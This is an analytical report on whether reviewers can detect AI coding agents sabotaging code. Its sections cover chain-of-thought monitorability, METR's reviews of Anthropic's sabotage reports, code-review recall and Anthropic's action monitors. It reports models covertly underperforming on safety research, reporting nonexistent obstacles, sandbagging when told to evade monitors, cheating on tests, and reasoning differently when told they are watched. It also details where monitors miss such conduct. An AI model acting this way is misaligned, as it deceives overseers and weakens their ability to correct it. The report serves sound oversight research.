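Anthropic's training methods give it some reassurance about sandbagging, in addition to its evidence about the model's goals. It rewards its models for doing well on many coding tasks that software can check automatically, so a general tendency to write failing code should lower their reward. Anthropic considers this only a weak protection. It does little against a flaw that the checks don't cover, because an edit with such a flaw would earn the same reward as a good one.

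### METR's objection about "instinctual" reasoning

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was probably not deceiving its testers. To do so reliably, the model would have had to devise a strategy for hiding its motives without writing down any of its reasoning, which Anthropic thought very unlikely. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objects that the model may not have to devise anything. Keeping quiet about misaligned goals could come naturally to it, or reinforcement learning could have taught it to. METR calls this sort of misaligned reasoning "instinctual".

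The disagreement is mostly about whether a model has to work out a strategy in writing or can learn it in training. Anthropic argues that a model can invent only so much without writing, but training could instill a rule as simple as "don't mention this." METR similarly argued that a model could learn from training to recognize tests without ever reasoning about whether it is being tested. METR was more concerned because Anthropic's training had put some pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning.

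METR also found Anthropic's use of "complex" too vague. It suggested stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer do it while hiding its reasoning. The no-CoT time horizons measured since then, such as three minutes for GPT-5.5, partly provide this, but they cover tasks in general rather than sabotage. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. It noted that existing models might be capable of such sabotage if no precautions were taken.

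METR still thought it unlikely that Opus 4 was doing much instinctual misaligned reasoning, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. In their response to the review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and they did not address instinctual reasoning separately. They reported that the review had contributed to training changes meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes should help when a model writes out its reasoning, but they can't help with a call that contains none.

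In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had no significant issue with the argument about code backdoors, but it did with the argument about diffuse underperformance, because that argument depends heavily on tests of the model's goals, and METR doubted that these tests were sensitive enough.

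METR's other criticism was that Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason without readable text when testers pushed it to do its best. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that it has no broad assessment of which sabotage-related tasks its models can do without extended thinking, its term for a chain of thought. It relied partly on maths tests, where it expected hidden reasoning to help most. METR disagreed, citing the example of a model deciding whether to cheat on a problem or give up. That decision takes little reasoning, and a model that kept it out of the text could collect the reward without alerting a monitor.

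### What models manage when someone asks them to

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could write reasoning, which the monitor could read, and 16% of the time when it could not write any. Anthropic concludes that a model with a hidden goal and this level of skill would almost certainly get caught, because most of its attempts would fail.

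The small difference between the two figures matters more for sabotage within one call, because it shows that switching off written reasoning barely reduced the model's success. Reasoning may have been of little use for these tasks, or it may have helped the model but also given the monitor more to read. Written reasoning did hinder the older Opus 4, which could not avoid mentioning the side task in it and so was much easier to catch.

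However, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse than reported. METR expected that more training could raise the score. The 16% success rate is also a poor guide to how often the model could add one flaw to one file, because the model has to complete a whole side task with tools.

METR has evidence against this. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes "competently evade monitoring" with their reasoning switched off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 but expected it to succeed as well. It gave no success rates, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give this result. On code specifically, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *AI Control* (2023) that GPT-4, when instructed, could write programs that contained a backdoor and still passed their tests.

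In all these experiments, researchers supplied the motive through an instruction or training, so the results show what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. None of this work reports a deployed model deliberately putting a flaw into someone's code. Anthropic's monitors and employees had found no actions in real use of its models that would contribute significantly to any of the eight pathways.

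Cheating is the closest thing to evidence about inclination. On one of METR's internal sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts. Cheating to pass a test is a short decision against the user's wishes that nobody asked the model to make, though it is not sabotage. Anthropic told METR that the model generally did reason in writing about its cheating in a test with impossible tasks. This is some evidence against the worry that models usually make such decisions without writing out their reasoning, at least when they have room to write.

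### How Anthropic's assessment has changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February and covering all of its models, kept the eight pathways and the rating of "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still thought the evidence could support "very low". The rating covers all the pathways together, so the change doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic now considers code backdoors easier. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi lists grading pressure on the chain of thought among the topics in the August report, which makes METR's concern about trained silence harder to dismiss.

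In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed in advance findings that would undermine its argument for later models. They include a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena and a capable new model designed to do dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text. The argument would also be undermined if a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 inserted an effective backdoor into Anthropic's production code undetected, even if researchers had told it to.

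## What does the reasoning text inside the call add to the logs?

If a model reasons in writing before it edits a file, the text may explain why it made the edit. A reviewer might find the model considering a harmful change, or misreading the ticket. But the model may never write down the reasoning that would show this. Tests on recent models suggest that written reasoning is good for exposing harm that the model has to work out how to do, but much less useful when the model can do the harm without working anything out first.

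### Who has the text

The reasoning often never reaches the interface log. A scaffold may drop it when the step ends. A provider may return only a summary, or an encrypted block as Anthropic does. Summaries can also be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were absent when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on long simulated hacking tasks. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR asked the company to confirm that METR's access included the raw reasoning, since a summary may leave out a remark the reviewer needs.

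One safety argument for withholding the text from users is that if they could read it and complain about it, developers would be under pressure to train it to look harmless, and it would then reveal less. This argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. The paper makes no recommendation for or against withholding the text.

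The provider often has to be the one to read the reasoning. OpenAI now runs a monitor on all external use of Astra that involves tools, and it covers the reasoning as well as the inputs and actions. If the billing company used Astra, OpenAI's monitor could process the ticket, the file and the model's stated reasons for the edit, but it might lack information about which checks the company's accountants rely on. The company's own reviewers would know about those checks but couldn't read the model's reasons.

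Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, wrote afterwards that not having the raw reasoning text would have greatly hindered their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). For a single bad edit, the text would mainly help investigators tell sabotage from a mistake. OpenAI makes the same point about sandbagging, where it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model tried and failed or never really tried.

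### Why a model might write down a bad intention

A reasoning model might write down a plan its developer would disapprove of because, according to Korbak and colleagues, reinforcement learning mostly rewards the final answer rather than the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

They give two reasons to expect useful evidence in the text. The first is necessity: a transformer can do only so many steps in sequence before it writes something, so it has to work through a hard enough task in text, which people can understand by default. The second is propensity: models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Models that cheat on a task or follow a malicious instruction on a web page often write this in their reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

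Necessity is the stronger reason, since a model can't omit reasoning text that it needs to complete a task. But it guarantees only that some reasoning appears. A model could write out the difficult part of an honest task and omit a harmful decision that required little reasoning. Propensity can disappear if training changes or the model detects that its reasoning is being read. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much past success at catching misbehaviour was due to necessity and how much to propensity.

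In the billing example, a reviewer would probably be relying on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning. Neither the date fix nor a simple weakened check is likely to need much written reasoning, so a model that mentioned the weakened check would do so out of habit.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one common test, they ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Korbak and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, concludes from some of these experiments that reasoning models mention influential hints more often than other models do, but still far from always.

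This problem is less serious because overseers can manage without a full account of the model's thinking. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can be useful evidence even when it does not faithfully explain the answer. For example, a model might give a poor explanation of why it changed a permission check and still reveal that it knew it was changing one.

Korbak and colleagues also object that most faithfulness tests use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. Using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that sufficiently difficult tasks do force models to reveal their reasoning.

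That is a good argument for monitoring to catch ambitious plans. It is weaker for one-step sabotage, because making a small harmful edit may be more like taking a hint than solving a hard problem.

### How OpenAI tests monitors

Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model did, or why, from the material it is given. OpenAI measures it with tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In each test, an agent does a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about it, and the researchers compare that answer with the correct one.

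| Type of test | What the agent gets | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A task with a hint or some other controlled change | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | A problem with few valid solutions, such as one that needs a certain theorem | Which steps the agent took |
| Outcome-property | A task whose result researchers can check for some property, such as cheating on a coding test | Whether the result has that property |

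The researchers repeat each test with different monitors. One sees the inputs and the reasoning, another sees the inputs and the actions, and a full-context monitor sees everything. They score each monitor with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

g-mean² = recall × specificity

Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but zero specificity, so it scores 0. One that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25.

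This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can mislead when harmful cases are rare. A monitor with 90% recall and 80% specificity scores 0.72, and so does one with 73% recall and 99% specificity. A flag from the first multiplies the odds of sabotage by 4.5 (90% divided by the 20% of harmless cases it wrongly flags), while a flag from the second multiplies them by 73. If the odds for an edit were 1 to 200 before the flag, they would rise to about 1 to 44 with the first monitor and 1 to 2.7 with the second. A company that reviews thousands of honest edits would much prefer the second monitor.

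On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and scores generally rose as models wrote more reasoning. OpenAI expects a monitor to catch many highly destructive actions without the reasoning. The reasoning matters more for misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work.

Seeing the actions matters more when the agent is trying to hide something. In another test, OpenAI gave agents real coding tasks from its own codebase and told them to also carry out an act of sabotage and conceal it. Monitors that could see the actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that saw only the reasoning. Agents almost never got past a monitor that saw both and was designed to catch as much as possible. OpenAI's production system, which has to decide which cases are urgent enough to wake the security team, did less well.

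Some differences between models in these tests mean little. One comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol depends mainly on two cases that a monitor missed. In another, Astra looked easier to monitor from its actions only because it hid stolen figures less skilfully than Sol did.

### How training can weaken the signal

If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by stopping the cheating or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and the penalty doesn't favour one over the other. Korbak and colleagues warn that even rewards for shorter or tidier reasoning could make the text less faithful. They don't rule out training directly on the reasoning, because it might also make models think in safer ways.

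Training can shape the reasoning even if developers don't grade it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, and then repair those tasks. Over several rounds of training, the cheating that remains is likely to be the kind the monitor doesn't detect.

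A developer may not know how much pressure training has put on its model's reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible for Claude. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its sabotage report.

The two organizations also disagreed about how to detect the effect. During training, known cases of cheating in Claude Opus 4's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning had declined at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model learning to hide something. METR took the concern more seriously because Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which could also have taught the model to be careful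 about revealing its cheating.

New models can also learn from transcripts of older ones. In an extreme example, Treutlein and colleagues deleted all the planning from the transcripts, and the new models still learned to sabotage. In ordinary training, a model might pick up a habit of bland or very brief reasoning from its predecessors, even if nobody graded its own reasoning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning harder to trust. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to control their reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word. Models were bad at this, and reinforcement learning made them more than ten times worse. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was about 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered this good news because a model that can't control its reasoning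 probably can't disguise it either.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

Astra was an exception to this pattern. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture are not responsible. It is still investigating the cause, and has found only that control rose along with the ability to solve tasks without writing.

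However, control is only an early warning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the monitoring test.

OpenAI's direct tests also show a substantial decline. Astra scored lower than Sol when monitors saw only the reasoning, and generally lower when they saw everything. It scored higher when they saw only the actions, though OpenAI attributes part of this difference to flaws in the tests.

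Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and most of the gap with Sol disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. A gap remained in a few tests. In one about health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the grounds it gave in its reasoning seemed independent of that opinion. Yet its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

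On coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, Sol also tended to write openly that it was getting around a rule, while Astra often described the same thing as normal code organization. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer would still find it less helpful than Sol's. After the billing edit, for example, the reviewer might read that the model had simplified the permissions code when it had removed a check.

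Astra also behaved differently when told it was being monitored. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system, which it seldom did unprompted. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra had not been told about monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning, but a monitor with the full context still caught all of them.

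OpenAI released Astra despite these results, mainly because its alignment tests showed Astra respecting safety restrictions more often than Sol. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

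The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, although monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had written in September that it would not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the industry to agree on a standard for monitorability.

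### Hard harm and easy harm

Two of OpenAI's experiments show how much the difficulty of the harmful part affects whether a model can hide it. In one, Astra had to do a software task, secretly solve a maths problem and pass on the answer without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a full-context monitor caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

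In the other experiment, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose in a multiple-choice test, which lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model that can find the right answer needs hardly any further reasoning to choose a wrong one. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

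Both experiments relied on instructions to misbehave, but similar behavior has occurred without such instructions. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning working solutions or reporting nonexistent obstacles. They describe this in a post quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a follow-up test with matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like work on AI capabilities.

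In most of the original sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that the poor work was strategic. He suggests that Astra may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. The reasoning sometimes included a brief ethical doubt. Such doubts could help researchers who compare many sessions, but they would be weak evidence about any one session.

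For the billing edit, the reasoning text adds another factor to the earlier calculation: how much more likely this text is under sabotage than under honest work, given the log and the edit. Suppose the odds of sabotage are 1 to 200 after a reviewer has looked at both. Suppose also that a monitor flags the reasoning behind 90% of sabotage that the model had to work out, 20% of sabotage that it could do straight away, and 1% of honest edits. (These numbers are invented.)

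| Kind of sabotage the reviewer is considering | Odds after a flag | Odds after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| The model had to work it out | About 1 to 2 | About 1 to 1,980 |
| The model could do it straight away | 1 to 10 | About 1 to 248 |

A flag on the reasoning text is useful evidence of both easy and difficult sabotage, because honest edits rarely cause one. If the reasoning looks clean, difficult sabotage is about ten times less likely, but the odds of easy sabotage barely change, so a reviewer still has to examine the edit almost as carefully as before.

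The boundary between the two rows also moves as models improve. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who want to rely on monitoring must also test what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. On maths problems, the UK's AI Security Institute put Sol's time horizon without written reasoning at 3.6 minutes and Astra's at 30.9, though leaked problems may have inflated Astra's figure. Some sabotage that Sol would have to work out in writing may therefore leave no trace in Astra's written reasoning.

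## What must a review of the action catch, and how well do reviews catch it?

Even if a model leaves its reasoning out of the text and the log reveals little, any harmful change it makes to a file is there for a person or a program to read and run. In studies, reviewers have noticed anywhere from about one in twenty to nearly all of the flawed code and dangerous commands, depending on who the reviewer is, what kind of flaw it is and how long the reviewer has been reviewing.

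### What to compare the edit with

The billing agent's edit corrects the due dates but also weakens the check on who may change an invoice. Programmers would usually submit it as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared code. The pull request shows the removed and added lines next to a short description, and somebody approves or rejects it.

Even if the log shows nothing suspicious, the reviewer can compare the edit with the ticket, which contained nothing about permissions. She can object to the permission lines without knowing why the model wrote them.

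She can also compare the edit with the company's security rules, which might allow only the accounts team to alter an invoice once it has gone out. An edit that breaks this rule is bad even if a vaguely worded ticket seems to allow it. Finally, she can compare the edit with its own description. If the description mentions only month-end due dates and some tidying up, it omits an effect the accounts team would care about.

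Some harmful edits would pass all of these comparisons. Suppose the new date calculation is right for the last day of the month but wrong in a case the ticket doesn't mention. The changed lines are the ones the ticket called for, no security rule covers them, and the description is accurate but incomplete. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to work out what the new lines do in cases the ticket doesn't mention.

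### How much people notice

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests they differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

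*Defying the Odds* (2024) studied developers who reviewed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Only 20% of the developers found a vulnerability. They tended to focus on whether the code worked, even though attackers could steal money through a flaw. Someone reviewing a fix for invoice dates may well focus on whether the dates are now right.

Reminding reviewers about security helps somewhat. In an online experiment with 146 participants, some who had overlooked a flaw found it when prompted to look for it, but many still missed it.

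Reviewers seldom discuss security unless prompted. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related code reviews, cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, dealt with security. It also cites Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but that the number of reviewers made little difference. So the billing company might gain little by asking a second person to skim the edit.

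Anthropic tested human attention on a larger scale with Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

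The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and they had little to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But ordinary users also approve 97% of these prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Still, a person who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

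A pull request probably gets more attention than a prompt that interrupts someone's work, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often people would catch the billing edit. The experiments on code are closer to that case, but they used familiar kinds of flaws, and the reviewers knew their task was to review.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models have become much better at reviewing code. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's AI review tool and found it ineffective at catching a wide range of known vulnerabilities. The tool made few comments, and most of them had nothing to do with the vulnerabilities.

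About a year later, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. The changes came from nine important systems, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol did best.

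Most earlier test sets worked backwards from the later repair, so the models did not see the change a reviewer would have seen at the time. Yang and colleagues used the original changes. All 265 had become part of the software, so any review they received had failed to stop them. The best models' results are therefore impressive, but the test can't show whether models are better than people overall, because it leaves out every flaw that people caught in time.

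The program around the model also affected recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often declined to give a finding. A security program from Anthropic raised recall by 7.7 points but cost more to run.

High recall is less useful if the model also flags a lot of harmless code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) asked models whether individual functions (short named pieces of a program) were vulnerable. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all the functions it was given. These results may be biased against the general models, because the paper promotes a specialised model with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Judging a function by itself may also be harder than judging a change in context, because the model can't see whether another part of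 the program already prevents the problem.

Both rates depend heavily on the kind of flaw. *ABSENTIA* (2026) presents a detector that uses language models to find broken access control, where a program lets people do things they have no right to do. The paper also tests the detector on a standard set of other flaws, in which an attacker's input misleads the program. These tests ran the detector first with MiniMax-2.5 and then with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows four of the nine categories.

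| What the attacker's input can do | MiniMax-2.5: flaws caught | MiniMax-2.5: false alarms | Sonnet 5: flaws caught | Sonnet 5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a database query | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Open files outside the permitted folder | 98% | 46% | 100% | 14% |
| Alter a search of a user directory | 69% | 54% | 100% | 46% |
| Run as part of the program's code | 45% | 45% | 50% | 9% |

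With Sonnet 5, the detector caught every flaw in eight of the nine categories and half of them in the remaining one. But while it raised no false alarms on database queries, it flagged almost half of the safe cases involving directory searches.

The weakened check in the billing program is an access-control flaw, the kind the detector was built for. *ABSENTIA* can't give a false-alarm rate for these flaws because calculating one requires cases known to be safe, and the real applications in its access-control test don't supply any. Access rules also differ between companies. A model can detect from the code that any employee can now change an invoice, but it may lack the information to determine whether the company wants this.

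A model can also reject a harmful change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores the verdict on a malicious pull request separately from whether the review identified the actual vulnerability and supported the finding with evidence from the code. Suppose a model rejected the billing edit because of a problem in the date calculation that didn't exist. A test that counted only rejections would record the review as a success, but the agent could rewrite the calculation and resubmit the edit with the weakened check still in it.

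A correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Developers may have had good reasons to ignore many of the agents' suggestions. The ones they adopted left the code longer and more complex than people's suggestions did.

### Should a person still look?

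*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents replace human inspection. Anthropic's study supports this for dangerous commands. An automatic check based on a language model blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session.

The study also suggests that people add little to the automatic check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They refused 13.6% of commands overall, so they would have refused about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. They did worse probably because these commands looked more harmless. Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

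This result is about distracted people and single commands. Anthropic still recommends human review when Claude makes high-stakes changes to live systems. For the billing edit, someone from the accounts team who spends ten minutes on the permissions lines could contribute knowledge that a model lacks, but a reviewer who just clicks "approve" adds very little.

### Static analysis and tests of fixed rules

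Static analysis tools examine code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. They are fast and apply the same rules to every line. According to *SeRe*, Charoenwet and colleagues found that a combination of several tools caught more vulnerabilities than single tools, but 76% of the combination's warnings were irrelevant. In a comparison of popular security tools, some of which also tested the running program, no tool found any flaw in eight of the 25 categories on a standard list of dangerous weaknesses.

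A static analysis tool would probably not flag the billing edit. Many well-written programs let every employee change a record. The edit is harmful because this company's policy doesn't allow this, and the policy can't be determined from the form of the code.

A policy that is a fixed rule can be written into a test. Anthropic describes tests that run automatically on new infrastructure code and check, for example, that two machines can't send each other network traffic if they should never be able to. The billing company could write a test that logs in as an employee from outside the accounts team, tries to change an invoice and passes only if the program refuses. If the edit had weakened the check, the test would fail, whether the model had meant harm or made a mistake. The test would also raise few false alarms, because it checks what the program does rather than what the code looks like.

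Such a test catches only problems that someone anticipated. The agent must also be unable to edit the test, or it could change what counts as passing when it changes the code.

The company could test the date calculation in a similar way, by running the old and new versions on every invoice from the past two years and listing the invoices whose due dates differ. The ticket implies that only invoices issued on the last day of a month should appear. If an invoice from the middle of March appears, the edit does something that nobody asked for. The reviewer can notice this without understanding the code, but the comparison can miss a harmful case that never occurred in those two years.

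When researchers applied four of these methods, including static analysis and manual attacks, to the same medical records program, each method found vulnerabilities that the others missed.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Permissions can stop a harmful action without anyone having to recognize it as harmful. The billing company could let the agent propose changes but not merge or release them, and it could restrict the agent to the files that handle dates. The file restriction would protect the permission check only if the check was in a different file from the date code.

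Anthropic uses limits of this kind to protect its most sensitive resources. A second employee has to approve access to its model weights, and network controls slow large transfers out of the systems that hold them. Anthropic considers its limits and monitors on network traffic a moderately effective extra defence against backdoors, because an attacker still has to reach the backdoor and get something out through it.

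Tight limits also make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent, is safe but takes work to maintain. Engineers have to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Many users therefore turn off the permission prompts.

Auto mode, the automatic check from the study with the paid testers, is a compromise in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning or explanations, so the agent can't use its reasoning or explanations to persuade the model to approve an action. The model can therefore block a harmful action even if the agent wrote no reasoning. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could catch a harmless-looking action when the reasoning reveals a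 bad intention.

The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, including 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

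In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Comparing the action with the ticket is difficult for a model too, because people seldom spell out everything they don't want.

Apollo Research later tested the check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the check to attacks Anthropic had seen.

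None of these figures apply to the billing edit, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without any check. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control, which records every change to the code. Checking commands before they run is sensible when they could delete a database within seconds, leaving no time for a later review, but exempting edits leaves a harmful code change entirely to the pull request's reviewers.

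### What the xz case shows about effects

A flaw that gets past every reviewer may still have effects that somebody notices. In the best-known recent example, from early 2024, a person or group contributing under the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use. The backdoor could have let anyone with a certain key run commands on other people's machines.

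*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor. He wrote that he was not a security researcher. He had noticed that remote logins on some test systems used a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. With the new version of xz, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He traced the extra half second to the backdoor. The affected versions had not yet reached most Linux systems.

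Freund's curiosity stopped an attack that could have been extremely damaging, but he could notice the backdoor only because it slowed down every login. The weakened check in the billing program would not slow anything down, and the invoices would look normal until somebody exploited the weakness.

The company could send an alert whenever someone outside the accounts team changes an invoice. The alert would need to use a separate list of team members, not the weakened check. It would reveal the flaw the first time anyone used it, so it would limit the damage but not prevent it. A customer complaint might reveal a wrong due date sooner.

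### Anthropic's monitoring in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company combined these methods. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. A Claude model also reviews it for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects, but the model's warnings don't block the change. Much early research code never enters the main codebase and so gets less review.

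Before that point, human review is inconsistent. Most users let Claude Code make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Other commands usually need approval, but Anthropic found that this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks people have become less careful because they almost never see anything malicious. Employees do often read or skim what the agent writes.

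A language model therefore monitors the agents' actions as well. For more than 90% of employees, it examines at least 10% of code edits and commands, after the agent has carried them out. The results go through several stages:

1. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.5, flags about 10,000 cases a week.
2. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A third step summarizes the transcripts that remain.
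4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Opus 4.5 was older than the model it monitored. This resembles trusted monitoring, in which a less capable model that people have better reason to trust screens the actions of a more capable one. Anthropic trusts its monitoring models mainly because people spent dozens of hours checking the models' outputs, and partly because the models have behaved well in real use.

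Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of harmful transcripts:

| Test cases | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from researchers working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts that people had edited to include harmful actions | 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The five edited transcripts are probably the most realistic, but five cases are too few to show much. A monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still catch all five about 24% of the time. Also, nobody had revised the transcripts after seeing what the monitor caught, as a determined attacker would.

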